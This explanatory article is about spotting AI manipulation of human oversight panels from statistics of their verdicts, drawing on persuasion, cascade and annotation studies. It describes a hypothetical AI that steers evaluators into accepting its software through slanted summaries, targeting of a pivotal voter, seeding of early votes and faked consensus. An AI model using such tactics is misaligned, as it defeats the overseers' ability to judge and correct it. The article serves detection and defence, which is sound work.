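# Detecting group-level manipulation of overseers from statistics of their verdicts

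## What does it mean for an AI to steer a group of evaluators?

Groups of people often check the work of AI systems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects. Three people independently judge each result, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. A group catches errors that one person would miss, but it also gives an AI that favours a particular answer more ways to influence the verdict. Besides influencing members individually, the AI might shape the material they all read, the order in which they vote, or what each believes the others think. Group-level manipulation is influence of this kind, and the question is whether statistical analysis of the votes could detect it.

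In a simple example, five people, A to E, vote on whether a piece of AI-written software is safe to accept. Each votes "accept" or "reject", and three matching votes decide the outcome. The AI that wrote the software also supplies a summary of what it does and answers questions about it. The five are evaluators, people whose judgment of an AI's output or conduct counts towards a decision about it. Together they form a panel, and each recorded judgment is a verdict. The AI-favoured verdict is the one the AI argues for or would benefit from, which here is "accept", whether or not the software is safe.

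### Steering and learning

The AI's summary will and should change some votes. If it explains that a suspicious-looking function is harmless, C may rightly switch from no to yes. Learning here means a change in verdicts that comes from better evidence or reasoning and makes them more accurate. Steering is influence by an AI that moves a panel towards a verdict whether or not that verdict is right. A steering AI will sometimes push for the right verdict because some of its work is sound, but it would have pushed the same way if the work had been dangerous.

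Most writing on AI manipulation defines it by its effect on one person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts influence as manipulation when it deliberately circumvents or weakens someone's capacity to reason, and as rational persuasion when it offers facts and arguments that survive scrutiny. The paper calls manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", between one model and one human, and reports tests on 10,101 participants as individuals. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in conversation, also defines manipulation by its effect on an individual's deliberation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to recognise manipulation in practice.

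A list of votes cannot settle that dispute, because it doesn't record anyone's reasoning. But if the monitor knows the right answers to some cases, it can use the list to check whether the votes followed the truth or the AI. One case is never enough, since an honest adviser can be confidently wrong. Over many cases, though, an honest adviser's mistakes should not all favour the adviser.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an experiment on individuals. Participants answered ten two-option questions for money. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model instructed to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when the AI argued for the right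 answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Those two figures average about 69%, so a supervisor who tracked only the overall error rate would have seen almost no change, even though the AI was influencing answers on both kinds of question. The experiment tested persuasion that the researchers had ordered, and it involved no panels. Even the 82.4% is doubtful evidence of learning, because some participants may simply have deferred to a confident partner, which also produces right answers when the partner argues for them.

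### Why checking each member is not enough

Suppose each of the five evaluators is right on 70% of cases, which is about the solo score in that quiz, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 (for exactly three, four and five correct votes), or about 84%. Condorcet published the general result, his jury theorem, in 1785. If voters are independent and all have the same better-than-even accuracy, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

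Now suppose that the AI always leads C to the wrong answer. The panel is then right only when at least three of the other four members vote correctly, which happens 65% of the time. Its error rate rises from about one in six to more than one in three, although A, B, D and E judge as well as before. An auditor who examines one member at random for signs of manipulation has a four in five chance of picking someone the AI did not influence.

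C's own record might not look alarming either. C is a pivotal member, an evaluator whose change of verdict would change the panel's decision, only when the other four split two against two, which happens in about 26% of cases. An AI that could predict these splits could manipulate C only in those cases and cause as many wrong decisions as if it manipulated C every time. C would then be right about 51% of the time instead of never.

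A small influence on every member is also hard to detect by checking members one at a time. If a slanted summary lowers each member's accuracy from 70% to 65%, the panel's accuracy falls from 84% to about 76%, assuming errors stay independent. Over 100 cases, chance alone moves one member's score by 4 or 5 points in either direction, so no single member's drop would stand out.

The errors would probably not stay independent, though. A secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another, but the votes remain correlated if the voters share evidence, concepts or working conditions. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in courtrooms and common in expert panels. When an AI writes the summary that everybody reads, it supplies part of that shared evidence. Adding members then eventually stops helping. In the more realistic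 version of the theorem in *Jury Theorems*, the circumstances in which a group judges limit its reliability, however large it is. If the summary misleads the typical reader in one case out of five, a panel of five hundred will still go wrong about that often.

### How members influence one another

If evaluators talk to each other or see each other's votes, an AI can also steer them through their influence on one another. Social psychologists distinguish two kinds of such influence, following *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955). Informational influence leads people to accept what others report as evidence about reality, while normative influence leads them to conform to what others expect of them.

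Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students to say which of three lines matched a given line, a task on which people working alone hardly ever fail. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and watched lights that supposedly showed the answers of three others. An accomplice controlled the lights, which were unanimously wrong on two thirds of the trials. Although nobody could see them, students made an average of 5.92 errors in the direction of the false answers, compared with 7.08 when they sat face to face with actors who gave the same wrong answers aloud. The largest effect came when the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups in the anonymous version. Errors rose to 12.47, and 7 of the 15 students in that condition mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others. This result is worrying for oversight panels, which are groups with a shared task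 by design. Students who first wrote down and signed their own answer made only 1.38 errors in the anonymous version. The experimenters manipulated the students deliberately, but no AI was involved.

Informational influence normally changes what people privately believe, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, whereas someone who conforms in order to belong may keep their old opinion. If D votes yes in the meeting and no on a private form the next day, D probably voted yes to fit in.

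Following others can also be rational and still damage the group. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another. Each person has a private, imperfect signal about the right choice and sees all earlier decisions. Suppose A and B have both voted to accept, and C's own reading of the code suggests rejection. Two votes outweigh one reading, so C accepts. C's vote carries no information, because C would have accepted whatever its own reading suggested. D and E face the same two informative votes, so they accept too. In an information cascade like this one, people follow earlier decisions and stop adding their own knowledge.

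With signals that are right 70% of the time, the formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues gives a chance of about 25% that a long line of people settles on the wrong choice. For the five evaluators, the same model gives a correct majority without manipulation in 75% of cases when they vote openly in turn (an undecided voter flips a coin) and 84% when they vote in secret. If the AI makes sure that the first voter is always wrong, and the others do not suspect it, the panel's accuracy drops to about 26% in the open vote and 65% in the secret ballot.

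Bikhchandani and colleagues applied this to a benign case, suggesting that someone who wants a village to adopt better sanitation should concentrate on persuading the early leaders. They also showed that cascades are fragile because they rest on very few informative decisions, however many people have joined. One modest piece of new public evidence can break a cascade, so an agreement that collapses at the first contrary fact is more likely to be a cascade than the result of five people checking the code.

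### The record of verdicts, and four routes into it

None of this is detectable if the panel keeps only its final decision. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of Norwegian research grants, notes that when a panel discusses an application and agrees on one score, that score hides whether the members were close or far apart. A usable record has a row for every verdict, with the evaluator, the case, the time and the condition under which the evaluator judged. An invented extract might look like this.

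| Case | Evaluator | Time | Condition | Read the AI's summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A | 10:02 | blind | yes | reject |
| 17 | C | 10:05 | blind | yes | reject |
| 17 | C | 10:40 | shared-information | yes | accept |
| 17 | A | 10:52 | shared-information | yes | accept |

Evaluators in the blind condition judge without seeing the other members' verdicts or arguments, while those in the shared-information condition see them before giving their own final verdict. A separate column should record whether evaluators also saw the AI's input. A monitor can tell from these rows that C changed first and A changed twelve minutes later, but not why C changed. Two more columns would help, one for the verdict the AI favours and one for the correct verdict in at least some cases. To fill in the correct verdict, a monitor can use planted cases, which have known answers, and insert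 them without the evaluators' knowledge.

The mechanisms above suggest four ways an AI could steer the panel. Each should leave a different trace, though each trace can also have a cause other than steering.

| Route | What happens in the example | Expected trace | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same push to everyone | All five read one slanted summary | All shift towards "accept" at once, even in the blind condition, and they err on the same cases | The summary was accurate and everyone learned from it |
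| A push on one member | The AI works on C in a private chat | C shifts first; the others follow only where they can see C's vote or arguments | C noticed something real and convinced colleagues |
| Control of what members see first | The AI gets a favourable vote or argument in front of the panel early | The same case receives different verdicts under different orders | A cascade with an accidental start |
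| Apparent consensus | The AI tells each member that the others have accepted | Members move towards a majority that the recorded votes, at that moment, do not contain | Somebody passed on an outdated count |

Statisticians would look for the first trace of steering in the residual correlation between two evaluators' verdicts, which is the correlation that remains after adjusting for the features of each case. The unadjusted correlation is weak evidence of steering, because competent people agree about obvious cases anyway.

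These traces are predictions from the voting models and from experiments such as the one with the false lights, which is a close human analogue of apparent consensus. Secret voting should block influence that passes from member to member, but it does not protect against the slanted summary, which reaches evaluators even when they are alone.

### Measuring agreement

Several of the traces involve evaluators agreeing more than they should, so a monitor needs a measure of agreement. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two evaluators give the same verdict. But two evaluators who accept nearly everything will agree on most cases even if they never look at them.

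Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides by the most that the pair could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose A and B each accept 90 of 100 pieces of software. They both accept 85, both reject 5, and differ on the other 10, so they agree on 90%. If each accepted 90% at random, they would both accept 81% of the time and both reject 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had accepted only half the software and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80.

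In the Remote Labor Index, for example, evaluators agreed on just over 94% of judgments. But in October 2025 the best AI agent passed on only 2.5% of projects, and two people who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The evaluators may well have judged with great care, but the agreement rate does not show that they did. Chance agreement also changes as AI improves. For an agent that passed on 40% of projects, it would be only 52%.

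Krippendorff's alpha applies the same logic to disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For A and B it is 0.45, nearly the same as kappa. Alpha works with any number of evaluators, with scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts, and when some people judged only some of the cases. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, used alpha because not everyone had rated every case, and computed it on the ratings people gave before they reconciled their differences. A monitor should also use the earlier ratings, since little disagreement is left to measure afterwards. In *RideWay* (2026), another test of AI agents, two human annotators agreed on 78.3% of 23 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663. Adding an automatic efficiency score as a third rater lowered alpha to 0.410.

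Both corrected measures can be misleadingly low when almost all verdicts are the same. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario in which kappa is negative although the observers agree on most cases. The readers in *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk*, a medical-imaging study, gave nearly every scan the top score. A few mismatches can then push alpha to zero, so the researchers used percentage agreement instead. Panels that accept most of an AI's work will routinely have this problem.

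For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between cases. It is near 1 when scores depend almost entirely on the case, and near 0 when they depend on who judged it or on noise. The intraclass correlation measures reliability, which can fall while agreement rises.

Hesselberg and colleagues found this combination in 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7, and the study measured disagreement as the average distance between a reviewer's score and the mean score for that application. The Foundation Dam had the smallest distance of the four funders, 0.54 points, but also the lowest intraclass correlation for a single review, 0.18. At the Kavli Trust, the distance was 1.00 point, yet the correlation was higher, at 0.26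 (Kavli had only twelve reviewers, so its figures are less certain). Dam's correlation was lower because its reviewers gave most applications similar scores, with a standard deviation of 0.84 against Kavli's 1.64, and so barely separated one application from the next.

The study gives an idea of what ordinary review looks like, though it did not test for manipulation by an AI or anyone else. Over ten years, disagreement fell by about 12% of its average level. Hesselberg and colleagues think this may reflect better matching and calibration of reviewers, so slow convergence is not by itself a sign of manipulation. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation came from particular applications or from individual reviewers' reactions to particular applications, and a monitor would have to distinguish any AI influence from it.

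The Dam result also suggests reading disagreement and the intraclass correlation together. If the five evaluators score safety from 1 to 7 and the AI persuades them to give everything a 5 or a 6, whether sound or dangerous, disagreement falls. The intraclass correlation falls too, because the scores no longer separate good software from bad. Evaluators who had learned would also agree more on each case, but they would still score good and bad software differently. A batch of uniformly good software would narrow the range of scores as steering does, and a monitor can't use measures of agreement to distinguish the two without already knowing the right answer to some of the cases.

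## What happens to a group's judgments when an AI takes part or assists?

An AI can shape what a group concludes without making its members agree more. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in groups of 24 as ordinary members. In each of 40 rounds, the players paired off at random and each wrote a description of the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The players had no given vocabulary, so a common way of describing the shape had to emerge from the pairings. The agents were instructed only to earn points by matching their partners and had no particular description to promote.

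The researchers measured agreement by turning each player's last description into numbers that represent its meaning, then averaging the similarity between all pairs of players. A score of 1 would mean that everybody wrote the same thing.

| Share of AI agents | Humans / agents | Final agreement | Change from the all-human group | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 / 0 | 0.695 | – | – |
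| 12.5% | 21 / 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% | agents (could be chance) |
| 33.3% | 16 / 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% | humans |
| 50% | 12 / 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | humans |
| 75% | 6 / 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% | humans |

The groups with 3 agents and with 18 agents reached similar levels of agreement, but on different kinds of description. With 3 agents, the final descriptions came from the humans and were built around words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, the group settled on lists of geometric parts ("triangle", "square", "asymmetrical"), and Chen and colleagues traced all the underlying concepts to the agents. On a 0-to-1 scale of how far a description compared the shape to something real, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.05. The six humans in the group with 18 agents ended up using its final description, but they reported agreeing with it less than the humans in the group with 3 agents agreed with theirs.

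Chen and colleagues could tell these groups apart, which the two agreement scores alone would not have allowed, because they had recorded where each side started and could measure who moved towards whom. The equivalent for the five evaluators is a blind verdict from each person before any contact with the AI or with colleagues. Without these verdicts, five matching votes to accept might mean either that the AI has adopted the panel's standard of safety or that the panel has adopted the AI's.

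In the middle rows of the table, the agents changed the group's language while agreement fell. In another test at 33.3%, the researchers told the agents to keep to their own descriptions. Agreement dropped by another 9.6%, and the ratio of the agents' influence on the group's concepts to their influence on its words more than doubled. A monitor that raises an alarm only when agreement rises would miss an AI that keeps to its own descriptions in this way.

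The experiment does not closely resemble oversight, because the shape had no correct description and so nobody could be misled about it. The agents also all came from one family of models. The counts of humans and agents suggest that there was only one group at each share of agents. Players in a group influence each other, so a second group of 24 with the same mix might have reached a different result. The contrast in content between the groups with few and many agents is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages at which agreement falls and recovers are not reliable.

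### Reviewers who use AI on the same paper

Panels are more likely to use AI as an aid than to make it a member. The largest existing example is scientific peer review, where several experts judge the same paper and many now consult a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Peer review shows what happens when panel members draw on similar sources, but it is not a case of steering, because the reviewers choose the tool themselves and the model has no known stake in the outcome.

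Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured whether reviewers still find different problems. An LLM lists the criticisms in each review, counting problems separately if they need separate fixes. It then compares the lists for each paper and groups criticisms that describe the same problem in the same part of the paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. If one review raises eight problems, another raises five, and they share one, the overlap is one in five, or 20%.

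At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 edition to 21.3% for 2027. The average number of criticisms per review barely changed, from 7.2 to 7.3, but the number of problems a third reviewer added that the other two had missed fell 11%, from 6.12 to 5.46.

A rise from one year to the next could have many causes, including a change in the papers, so Gusev also compared reviews of the same paper. He used a detector called MELD to flag reviews that an LLM had probably written or edited, with a threshold strict enough that it flagged only about one in a thousand reviews from before 2023. Within a paper, two flagged reviews overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 3.0 percentage points at ICLR in 2024–2025, 4.5 points at ICLR in 2026–2027, and 5.4 points across five journal sources. This comparison holds the case constant, as residual correlation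 is meant to do, so glaring flaws in a paper can't explain the gap.

Gusev tested two other explanations for the gap. The first is that a program may match criticisms more easily when they are written in the same LLM prose. Gusev took pairs of human reviews of 600 papers from before 2023 and had an LLM rewrite them while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style accounts for only part of the gap. The second is that the detector may flag people who make common criticisms with or without AI. If so, flagged reviews should overlap more than others even before ChatGPT. When Gusev flagged the top 45% of detector scores among ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023, the flagged pairs overlapped less than the others in 2020 to 2022 and by almost the same amount in 2023.

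That leaves a real association between LLM use and repeated criticisms, but not proof that one causes the other. Reviewers who use an LLM may differ from those who don't, for instance in how much time they have. Nor does a flag distinguish a review that an LLM wrote from one that it polished. Overlap between two *unflagged* reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If all pairs had risen by that much, ICLR's increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways that leave no trace in the text, and a monitor that relies on detecting AI-written prose would miss such use.

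### Can reasons converge while scores do not?

A randomised experiment at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, seems at first to point the other way. ICML had two policies on LLM use in reviewing for 2026. The conservative policy banned reviewers from using LLMs. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly moved a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy to the conservative one (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026).

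The policy made almost no difference to the outcome. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score was 3.31 for papers under the ban and 3.32 for the rest, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Kim and colleagues also randomised some reviewers, and compared the two kinds of review on 940 papers that received both. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.07. The only consistent effect was that reviews were between 5.5% and 7% longer under the permissive policy.

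What this result can show about AI use depends on how much the policies changed reviewers' behaviour. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. But a detector run on a sample of reviews classed 48% of those from reviewers randomised to the ban as human-written, against 35% of those from reviewers randomised to the permissive policy. If the survey is right, the confidence interval allows for AI use shifting an individual score by about a tenth of a point. If the detector is more accurate, and the policy changed only about one review in eight, an effect of half a point would still fit the data.

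The experiment also measured average scores and not how closely reviewers agreed. Ten reviewers who score a paper 1 or 6 can have the same mean as ten who all score it 3 or 4. The published figures give only indirect evidence about agreement. If AI use had made reviewers' errors on the same paper more alike, averaging would have cancelled fewer of those errors, and the papers' mean scores would have been more spread out. The standard deviation of those means was slightly smaller under the permissive policy, at 0.72 against 0.74. A general narrowing of scores could hide the effect, but the figures show no sign of a large increase in shared error.

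Both results can be true, because Gusev did not measure scores, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers raised the same problems. Two reviewers can both complain about a missing comparison, perhaps because an LLM pointed it out to them, but disagree about whether it is fatal or minor. The ICML rules encouraged this division of labour by allowing LLMs to help with reading but not with judging. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no study has yet compared reasons and scores in the same randomised panels.

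Scores also converge when AI systems judge. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. They also had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers and compared the text of these reviews with the human ones. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for two human reviews, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning.

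Some of that extra similarity has nothing to do with the paper being reviewed. Human reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.470, compared with 0.646 for reviews by GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for reviews by Claude. One stock question, beginning "how does the method handle", appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. Similarly, two evaluators who accept nearly everything will usually agree, whatever the case. A monitor can correct for stock wording much as it would for that kind of agreement, by comparing the similarity between reviews of the same case with the similarity between reviews of different cases. Gusev's method largely avoids the problem because it matches specific criticisms. In a check on reviews of different papers, it found an overlap of only 0.4%.

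A panel's evaluators can lose their independence without their verdicts showing it. Suppose that all five evaluators ask the same assistant which parts of the software deserve attention, and it directs them to the same three functions. They may split three to two on those functions, so their votes look independent, and still all overlook a dangerous fourth function. Recording each evaluator's reasons would reveal the problem sooner than recording verdicts alone.

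### When everyone sees the AI's suggested answer

Peer reviewers decide for themselves how to use AI, but in annotation (labeling text or video), the software often shows everyone a suggested answer. The whole group is then pushed toward the same answer. Experiments on these suggestions have the advantage of a comparison group that received none.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people judged each of 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some saw only the excerpt, while others also saw labels from GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that named an AI as the source, or as highlighted choices on the screen. The researchers then measured the share of GPT-4's labels that the group also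 applied.

| How many of the five had to apply the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The typical majority rejected most of GPT-4's labels without suggestions on the screen, but accepted more than four in five with them. As a result, majorities found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 19 excerpts with the text suggestions, up from 4 without help.

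Little about the individual workers would have revealed this. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, so they had not simply clicked through, and they reported more confidence in their answers. They failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as the unaided workers did. Those questions were easy, and nearly everybody had answered them alike in an earlier trial, but such questions are a common way to check annotators. An auditor who relied on similar checks for an oversight panel would have passed all of these workers.

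Schroeder and colleagues then graded the AI against the human majority, as an overseer would. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the AI's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Its answers were identical in both cases, so its score rose by two thirds because the panel's labels had moved towards its own. The score for Llama, a model from Meta, rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

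The verdicts show the pattern that a steering AI would produce with a slanted summary, although nobody designed these suggestions to mislead and the models did not benefit from a higher grade. This pattern also explains why the researchers warn against treating high agreement between workers as evidence that labels are reliable, as annotation projects usually do. When everyone sees the same suggestion, agreement rises whether the suggestion is right or wrong. High agreement then supports the labels only if there is separate reason to think that the AI judges better than the people. For a theme like "trust and rapport", there is no answer key to settle whether it does.

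Comparing one AI's suggestions with another's can be a weak check, because two models can share a way of reading a text that people do not share. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with a score of 0.62, well above the match between either model and the unaided humans.

In a smaller study, suggestions had a weaker effect. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 volunteers to mark events in surveillance-style videos and label each as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer annotated five videos from scratch and five for which a model had already proposed segments and labels. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of volunteers was 0.62 without the model's proposals and 0.67 with them.

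Gutiérrez and colleagues call this increase ambiguous because two different changes could produce it. People who saw the same event may have stopped differing by a second or so about when it began, which loses nothing, or they may have stopped interpreting the event differently, which loses the information a second annotator is meant to provide. To find out which, the researchers split the disagreement into parts. The spread of end times fell by about two fifths and the spread of start times by about a quarter, but the diversity of labels hardly changed. Label entropy, which is zero when everyone picks the same label and grows as choices spread out, went from 1.18 to 1.17 for the type of event and from 0.64 to 0.60 for normal versus abnormal.

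So most of the extra agreement seems to have been about timing. The editing logs support this, since the volunteers left only 24% of the proposed segments untouched and relabelled half of them. But they never deleted one, and a person starting from a blank screen might not have marked some of those events at all. With 18 people and 30 videos, the study was too small to detect a subtle shift in labels, as the researchers acknowledge.

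The two annotation studies differ in too many ways to say why only one found a large effect on labels. The method of Gutiérrez and colleagues is useful for oversight either way. If evaluators record which risks they found, how severe each one is and whether to accept the software, a monitor can see which of these judgments an AI's input has made more alike. More agreement on where a bug is would be welcome, but the monitor would need an explanation if evaluators agreed more that the bug doesn't matter.

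### An AI that argues for one side

In all of these studies, the AI influenced people without trying to persuade them. An AI trying to get software accepted would presumably argue for it, and AI systems have become very good at arguing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money,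 an AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage appears to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied. An evaluator's sense of having been misled would therefore be a poor way to detect steering.

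These were one-to-one chats in which researchers had told the AI to persuade, and no participant belonged to a panel, but the results could still matter for one. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. If three of the five evaluators intend to reject the software, a single change of mind reverses the decision. If each of the three changes their mind independently with the probabilities above, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%, with the AI, and between 56% and 71% with a human advocate. Opinions on public policy are probably easier to move than a verdict on code, and some people would have changed their rating anyway, so these figures only illustrate how a majority vote can magnify individual persuasion when the panel is closely divided.

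Several writers doubt that the results of such experiments carry over well to the outside world. Karthik Tadepalli argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere have access to this technology, so if it worked as well as the studies suggest, its effects should be visible by now, and he sees no evidence of them (Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, reaches the same conclusion but qualifies it with "probably". Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also thinks it may be harder to turn the ability into real influence (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*).

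Hackenburg and colleagues give some of the reasons themselves. Their participants were paid, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend on an unsolicited political message. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

These objections are persuasive about elections but much less so about oversight. Evaluators are paid to study the AI's explanations, sometimes for hours, and they record a verdict soon afterwards, while any effect is near its peak. Even if an evaluator later returns to their original opinion, the panel may already have approved the software. It is more reassuring that evaluators know they are judging an AI and can often test its claims by running the code, whereas participants in a chat about policy had little to check against. Prior knowledge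 also seems to help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But even the better-informed participants were ordinary members of the public, and the experiments did not test specialists on questions in their own field.

### AI in a group's discussion

Most experiments in which an AI takes part while a group makes up its mind have tested whether the AI can help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision in which each member knew something the others did not, so only a group that pooled its information could reliably identify the best candidate. The share of groups that agreed on the best candidate was 32.6% without an LLM and 56.5% with one that summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and played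 devil's advocate. The LLM did not know the answer, so it could not have been pushing the groups towards it.

Facilitated groups exchanged more messages signalling agreement, and more of them converged on one candidate. Learning can produce this pattern, but a monitor would also expect it from steering. Here the known correct answer shows that the change was for the better. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an earlier experiment with the same type of task, reports that an LLM facilitator got members to share more of what they knew without lengthening the discussion, which may explain why facilitation helps. The facilitator did not solve the separate problem of weighing that information.

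But a facilitator has considerable power over a discussion, because it decides which remarks go into the summary, whom to encourage and which view to challenge. In one version of the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the LLM also messaged each member privately. An AI that preferred one candidate could use all of these methods to draw out the members whose information favoured its choice and leave the others alone, without stating anything false. The record would then show lively participation and growing consensus, as it did in the groups that received honest help.

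Studies of adversarial AI in groups have so far mainly used games. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) examines group decisions in which players accuse one another and defend themselves, and some have goals opposed to the rest of the group. The researchers found similar tendencies in groups of LLMs and in mixed groups of humans and LLMs. Persuasive models took the initiative and drew attention to themselves, while compliant models went along with the discussion, which the researchers suggest can help a model in an adversarial role blend in and escape early detection. If this also happens on panels, a monitor that looks for the most forceful participant may miss the adversarial one.

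Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI tries to win over a real oversight panel. The games come closest, but their players were not deciding whether to approve an AI system, and the researchers assigned the hostile roles.

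## Does growing agreement mean that the evaluators have learned?

Suppose the five evaluators vote separately on twenty pieces of software, discuss them, and vote again. They disagree on ten before the discussion and on only two afterwards. They may have pooled what each had noticed and come closer to the truth, or they may have adopted the view of the most confident member or of the AI. The new votes could look the same either way.

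A separate panel that judges the same software, with no contact with the first, can help to distinguish these explanations. If discussion brings each panel closer to the truth, it should also bring the panels' verdicts closer to each other. If members only move towards one another, the panels will reach different verdicts, and agreement about the same case will rise within each panel but not between them.

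This works even if the panels learn different things. One panel may discover a security hole and the other a missing test, but each discovery makes that panel's scores a better guide to safety. When two panels make independent errors, the correlation between their scores is the product of their correlations with the truth. Two panels that each correlate at 0.6 with the truth will correlate at 0.36 with each other. If discussion raises both to 0.8, the correlation between them rises to 0.64. A monitor can therefore estimate whether the panels have become more accurate without knowing the right answers, provided that their errors are independent.

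### What happened when experts compared notes

The test comes from medicine, where hospitals ask physicians to judge each other's work. In one experiment, 13 board-certified physicians reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients with serious laboratory abnormalities, such as kidney failure or low potassium. They rated how far medical care had caused the abnormality and how good the care had been. Each physician rated a record alone, discussed it with a partner, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated it again. They completed 741 reviews in all.

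| Reliability of the ratings | Same pair, before | Same pair, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did medical care cause the problem? | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care overall? | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After discussing a record, physicians agreed much more with their partners but hardly more with physicians who had discussed the same record with somebody else, and the researchers called the improvement illusory.

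These figures can be treated roughly as shares of the variation in ratings. On the question of cause, physicians from different pairs shared 36% of the variation before discussion, partners shared another 10% only with each other, and the remaining 54% was individual. After discussion, the shares were 40%, 31% and 29%. Discussion reduced individual disagreement by 25 percentage points, but 21 of those points became agreement between partners only, and just 4 became agreement across pairs.

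Partners also agreed more than strangers *before* they discussed a record (0.46 against 0.36). The researchers suggest that people who work in pairs learn to be consistent with each other. A panel that has worked together for months may bring shared habits to its blind verdicts, so a monitor should not assume they are independent.

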